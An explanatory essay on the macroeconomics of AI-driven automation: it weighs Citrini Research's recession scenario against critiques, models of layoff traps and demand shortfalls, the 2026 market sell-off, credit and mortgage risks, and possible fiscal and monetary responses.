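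In the scenario, AI agents become so good at programming that companies can build software they used to buy. Software suppliers have to cut their prices, so they lay off staff and spend the savings on AI, and other companies with many office workers do the same. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled but its total costs are lower, so it can keep automating even when sales are weak. Profits rise at first, and the S&P 500 approaches 8,000 in October 2026. Consumers' AI agents compare every price and avoid card fees, which ruins businesses that relied on customers not shopping around.

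In Citrini Research's scenario, laid-off professionals take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 now drives for Uber for $45,000, and people like her push down the pay of other drivers. Those who still have office jobs save more because they fear they will be next. The top tenth of earners do more than half of all consumer spending, so Citrini assumes a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3% to 4%. Companies respond to weak sales by buying more AI and laying off more people. By the second quarter of 2027 the economy is in recession.

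The damage then spreads to lenders. Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, have financed buyouts of software firms that are now losing their customers. Life insurers hold many of these loans, and regulators make the insurers raise capital or sell assets while prices are falling. Share prices crash in November 2027.

Mortgages come under strain next in Citrini Research's scenario. The borrowers have excellent credit scores and made 20% down payments, but lenders had assumed that these borrowers' salaries would last. Many borrowers keep up their payments only by draining their savings and cutting other spending. House prices fall 11% in a year in San Francisco, and more borrowers there start to miss payments. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak, and labour's share of GDP has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. Federal revenue is 12% below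 forecast just as more people need help. There is no full mortgage crisis yet, but Citrini Research expects one would deepen the fall in share prices to about 57%.

The scenario appeared on a Sunday. The next day, the Dow Jones index fell 800 points and IBM's shares lost 13%. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, thinks the scenario may have played a role, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests this may have been the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". But *The Economist*, quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, found the S&P 500 almost where it had been at the end of 2025, although software shares were a third below their peak. Investors feared for particular companies but were not pricing in a general collapse.

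The Center also asked finance experts whether an AI productivity boom in services would substantially lower the share prices of companies with many white-collar staff. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed.

### Who would buy the output

Citrini Research uses the phrase "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. The trading firm Citadel Securities replied two days later. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) points out that somebody must buy whatever the economy produces:

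**Output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports**

If output grows while workers spend less, some other kind of spending must be growing. This is a good reply to the idea of ghost GDP, but it does not rule out a slump. Output also equals total spending in a depression, because companies that cannot sell their goods produce less. Output does fall in the Citrini scenario once the recession starts.

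The outcome depends on whether other spending grows as fast as workers' spending shrinks. In the example company, staff lose $30 million of pay, of which $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. Citadel Securities argues that lower prices leave consumers with more to spend, and that owners can spend their profits, invest them or pay tax on them. Krugman similarly expects people outside the disrupted industries to spend more as AI lowers prices.

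Capital owners may spend less of the income that shifts to them than workers would have. Suppose workers spend 95% of their income. The table shows how much more investment, government spending or exports the economy would need each year to offset the resulting fall in consumption.

| Path | Fall in labour's share | Extra spending needed each year if owners spend 70% of their income | If they spend 30% |
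|---|---|---|---|
| Slow path | 13 points in 20 years | 0.2% of output | 0.4% |
| Citrini scenario | 10 points in 4 years | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Fast path | 33 points in 10 years | 0.8% | 2.1% |

After ten years on the fast path, other spending would have to be higher by 8% to 21% of output. Citadel Securities put AI investment at 2% of GDP in early 2026, so further growth in data-centre construction could fill the gap for a few years. But if construction then stopped, the economy would lose that spending after workers had already cut theirs.

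The shift in income alone is too small to explain 10% unemployment within about two years. Citrini's crash also depends on frightened workers saving more and lenders lending less. A central bank could normally offset a gap of 0.6% of output a year by lowering interest rates, unless they were already close to zero. In a model by the economists Fornaro and Wolf, summarised in BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, automation moves income to owners who spend less of it, and the economy can fall into a liquidity trap, where rates cannot drop far enough to restore demand. Fornaro and Wolf conclude in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* that government and central bank policy may determine whether AI brings a boom or a slump.

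Citadel Securities says a lasting slump would require much faster AI adoption, near-total replacement of workers, no government response, little new investment and unlimited computing power. It considers this combination unlikely, partly because demand for computing power would raise its price until people became cheaper for some tasks. But an ordinary recession only requires spending to fall faster than anything replaces it for a year or so.

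### Companies that lay off one another's customers

When a company lays off staff, those workers spend less, and most of the lost spending would have gone to other companies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, build a model in which this leads companies to automate more than is good even for their owners. In the model, several identical companies in one industry choose how many jobs to automate, knowing exactly how layoffs will affect their sales.

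The paper's illustrative numbers are easiest to follow for a job that pays $100,000. AI does the job for $30,000, so the company saves $70,000. The worker recovers 30% of her pay from a new job or benefits. She spends half of her income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35,000 of sales. If it has seven companies, each loses $5,000. Switching to AI costs almost nothing for the easiest job and $100,000 for the hardest. A company keeps automating until

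**Cost of switching the next job = saving − lost sales / number of companies**

With seven companies, each automates 65% of its jobs and stops when the next one would cost $65,000 to switch. If the seven decided together, they would count the full $35,000 of lost sales and stop at 35%.

| Companies in the industry | Jobs automated | Change in workers' income | Change in profit per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
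| 1 | 35% | −24.5% | +$6,100 |
| 7 | 65% | −45.5% | +$1,600 |
| Very many | 70% | −49% | 0 |

Competition therefore hurts both workers and owners in this model. Companies could promise one another to limit automation, but each would gain by breaking the promise. Better AI makes the problem worse. If a machine produces more than the worker it replaces, each company has another reason to automate, which is to win customers from its rivals, but no company gains customers when they all automate.

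Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income would not change how much companies automate, because it does not affect what a company gains from one more layoff. A tax on profits would not change it either, because it takes the same fraction of profits however much the company automates. A tax of $30,000 on each automated job would work, because that is the loss each layoff imposes on the other six companies.

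The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, but relaxing this assumption changes little. If owners spent half their profits on those products, the seven companies would still automate 61% of jobs. A more serious limitation is that output never falls in the basic model, because machines produce as much as the workers they replace and companies sell all of it at a lower price. The model can therefore explain lower profits but not a recession. It doesn't produce Citrini's spiral either, because weak sales don't make a company automate more in the model.

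Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that falling profits during mass layoffs would be evidence of the trap. So far profits have risen strongly. They acknowledge that job losses have not yet been large or fast enough to test the idea.

Weak demand could slow automation. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, simulates an economy in which companies invest in new technology only if they expect enough customers. As workers lose income, the market shrinks and automation stalls. Growth rises at first and then drops below its old trend of 2% a year, while labour's share falls by less than it would if AI kept improving itself. This contradicts Citrini Research's claim that the spiral has "no natural brake", although the brake in this simulation is economic stagnation. The two accounts differ partly because a company needs buyers before it develops a new product,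 but can save money by replacing staff even when its market is shrinking.

### Where debt, speed and slow policy matter

Each step in the Citrini scenario could happen without causing a crisis.

| Step | What could turn it into a crisis | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs reduce spending | Pay falls faster than other spending grows | New jobs, investment, public aid |
| Weak sales lead to more automation | Companies can replace staff within months | High switching costs, scarce computing power |
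| Homeowners miss payments | Large mortgages and falling house prices | Savings, home equity, forbearance |
| Private credit funds lose money | Their investors and lenders have to sell assets | Long-term funding and little borrowing |
| Tax revenue falls | The government cuts spending or delays aid | Borrowing and automatic benefits |

Krugman thinks AI could cause a recession only if the people and companies it hurts are deep in debt, because they would then have to cut spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He sees no evidence of this, and he knows of no economic crisis caused by new technology disrupting industries. The technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended.

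Household debt looks manageable now, but a fall in pay would make it less so, even without new borrowing. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, reports that debt payments take about 11% of household income, compared with 16% around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. If a family that lives on wages spends 11% of its income on debt and its pay falls 32%, as total wages do on the fast path, the same payments would take 16% of its income.

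Mortgage lenders have some protection even then. If a buyer puts 20% down and selling costs are 6%, the price has to fall about 15% before the lender loses any principal. The 11% fall in San Francisco in the Citrini scenario would not be enough, so recent buyers with small down payments would bear most of the losses unless prices kept dropping.

Speed matters because people need time to find new work and pay down their debts. The economist Anil Kashyap told the Kent Clark Center that the scenario has large organisations responding "way, way more quickly than is plausible". In that scenario, labour's share falls by 2.5 percentage points a year. This is about twice the recent drop of 1.2 points in a year, although the two figures use different measures.

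### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and AI companies were among the hardest hit. *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners* (Carbonaro, 2026) gives the changes between 6 October and 20 November.

| | Change in price |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | nearly −12% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −18% |
| Alphabet | −23.7% |
| Meta | −24.1% |
| Nvidia | −47.5% |

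The timing matches the Citrini scenario, in which shares peak in October 2026, but the pattern differs. In the scenario, chip makers keep prospering while companies that sell to consumers suffer. In reality, Nvidia lost nearly half its value, which looks more like doubt about the AI boom than fear of its success. Part of that fall came from the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive during this period, and the shares rose 31.5% on the day he returned.

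Furman puts the US stock market's value at 286% of GDP, higher than in 2007. A 12% fall across the whole market would reduce paper wealth by about 34% of GDP. If people cut spending by 1.6 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, as estimated in an earlier section, consumption would drop by about 0.5% of GDP. A 38% fall, as in the Citrini scenario, would reduce it by about 1.7%. That could contribute to a recession but would be unlikely to cause a depression by itself.

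Furman also expects a modest effect, because households did not increase their spending much when share prices rose. The BIS is more worried, because Americans now hold far more in shares relative to their incomes than they did in 2010. Both can be right, since households may cut spending only slightly for each dollar they lose but could lose more in a crash now that they own more shares.

Whether a crash becomes a financial crisis depends mostly on who has borrowed to buy the assets. Furman finds the United States much safer in this respect than it was before the 2008 crisis.

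| | Around the 2008 crisis | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Household debt | 98% of GDP at its peak | 66% of GDP |
| Borrowing by firms that held the risky assets | 30 to 40 times their own capital, or more | About $1 for each $1 of their own capital |
| How they borrowed | Often overnight | For periods closer to the length of their loans |

The current borrowing figures are for business development companies, which make many private credit loans. Before 2008, investors believed mortgage-backed securities were completely safe and used them as collateral for overnight loans. When prices fell, lenders could demand their money back the next morning. Investors in AI debt could also lose a great deal, but fewer of them would have to sell everything at once.

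Furman is also reassured that lenders are already nervous. CoreWeave, which borrows to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out, issued bonds that pay 9.6% a year. The bonds now trade at such a low price that a buyer would earn about 15% if CoreWeave repaid in full. Investors who demand that much for the risk of default are unlikely to be relying on the money as if it were cash.

However, high interest rates protect lenders only against risks they can see. The BIS warned in June that AI companies disclose little about many of their deals, and that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. Chip makers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI developers, which then commit to buying chips or computing power from them. If a developer fails, its backers can lose both their investment and a customer. The BIS also found that investors in the largest US shares were accepting unusually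 little compensation for risk, so shareholders seemed much less worried than lenders.

AI companies are also borrowing more. Investment by the five biggest AI spenders used up about half of the cash their businesses generated in 2024 and 95% over the latest four quarters. New borrowing paid for about 9% of that investment in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026.

Official warnings became stronger over the year. In January, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate, provided AI companies met investors' high expectations for earnings. By June, the BIS was warning that disappointing returns could turn the boom into a long investment bust and cause lending to companies to dry up. It compared the boom with those in canals, railways, electrification and the internet, which all involved useful technology and ended in recession. Carbonaro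 reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in October that weaker AI investment or profits could trigger a fall in asset prices, and that borrowing and concentrated holdings could make the losses worse. The European Central Bank issued a similar warning in November. These reports describe what could make a fall dangerous but do not predict when one will happen.

### How a bust could speed up automation

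Workers would not necessarily be safer if the AI boom failed. *What if an AI bubble bursts* (Rosalsky, 2026) describes research on past recessions suggesting that downturns can accelerate automation. This fits Zhang's finding that companies with many routine workers replace more of them when growth is weak. An AI crash could therefore start a recession in which companies replace workers they would otherwise have kept for a few more years.

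A bust could also make AI cheaper to use. Suppose an accounting firm can rent AI for $60,000 a year to replace a junior accountant who costs $50,000. The rent covers $20,000 for electricity and upkeep and $40,000 to repay the cost of the hardware. If the data centre's owner goes bankrupt and a new owner buys it for a quarter of what it cost to build, the rent can drop to $30,000, and the firm then has a financial reason to replace the accountant.

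Whether a crash would stop automation depends on why the boom failed. If AI could not do the work, companies would lay off staff in the recession without replacing them with machines. If AI worked well but competition had driven its price too low for AI companies to profit, automation would continue after their shares collapsed.

A crash would also make it harder to finance better AI. Companies could therefore use more existing AI while developers made slower progress on new models. In Caballero's model, an early correction can stop AI capital from reaching the level at which it sustains itself. Evidence from past recessions concerns machines and software that had already proved useful, so it supports a faster spread of existing AI more than an earlier arrival of full automation.

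### What could stop a slump

The main protection against a banking crisis is capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. Furman puts it at about 13% at large US banks. But much of the lending to AI companies comes from outside the banks. Direct lending funds have quadrupled their loans to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. When many small investors asked for their money back, some funds sold assets to repay them, even though their contracts did not require it. Banks also lend to these funds, and the BIS considers the links hard to trace.

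Lenders can help homeowners through forbearance, but the mortgage calculations showed that it works much better for people who lose a job than for people who lose their profession. Unemployment benefits have the same weakness. They start automatically and support spending while people look for work, but they usually end after some months.

A government could pay displaced workers for longer. At the earlier spending rates, taking a dollar from an owner who would have spent 70 cents of it and giving it to a worker who spends 95 cents would add only 25 cents to total spending. Borrowing the dollar instead could immediately add close to 95 cents. Borrowing is therefore more useful at the start of a slump, but governments have less room for it than they used to. The BIS calculates that rich countries' deficits before interest, adjusted for the state of the economy, have averaged 1.9% of GDP since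 2022, up from 1.1% over the previous two decades.

A small tax on AI would not pay for much. *Modeling ghost GDP* estimates that a 3% tax on $3 trillion of AI revenue would raise $90 billion, enough to replace at most 35% of the lost consumption in its mildest scenario and 3% in its most severe, which has 20% unemployment. The severe scenario also assumes that share prices fall by 83% to 96%, which is hard to reconcile with companies saving so much on wages, so its estimates of total losses are better read as the result of its assumptions than as a forecast.

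Central banks could lower interest rates, which would support house prices and reduce some borrowers' payments. As Citrini Research points out, lower rates would not make an accountant's skills valuable again. They could still help her find other work by keeping demand up, so Citrini's scenario gives too little weight to monetary policy.

Central banks would find it difficult to judge how far to cut rates. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI changes both what the economy can produce and how much people spend, which makes it harder for central banks to tell how strong the economy is. If unemployment rose because machines had replaced people, a central bank might leave rates too high because it believed lower rates could not help. Inflation could also prevent cuts. By mid-2026, conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, and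 investors expected several central banks to raise rates.

The speed of any response also depends on politics. Citadel Securities expects democratic governments to act if AI threatens large numbers of workers. In the Citrini scenario, they argue instead. The right condemns payments to displaced workers as Marxism and says that taxing AI would hand the lead to China, while the left fears that AI companies will write the tax to suit themselves. Protesters block the entrances to Anthropic's and OpenAI's offices for three weeks. Governments borrowed heavily and quickly during the pandemic, which supports Citadel Securities' view, but people expected that emergency to end, whereas an AI slump might have no obvious end. The companies that profited from AI could also pay lobbyists to oppose new taxes.

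Governments might also notice the problem late. Citrini Research assumes that well-paid workers can live on their savings for two or three quarters after losing their jobs, so the fall in spending would not show up in the data straight away. Congress could prepare by passing a law that automatically extends unemployment benefits whenever the unemployment rate rises above a set level. The extended payments could then begin before politicians agreed on the cause.
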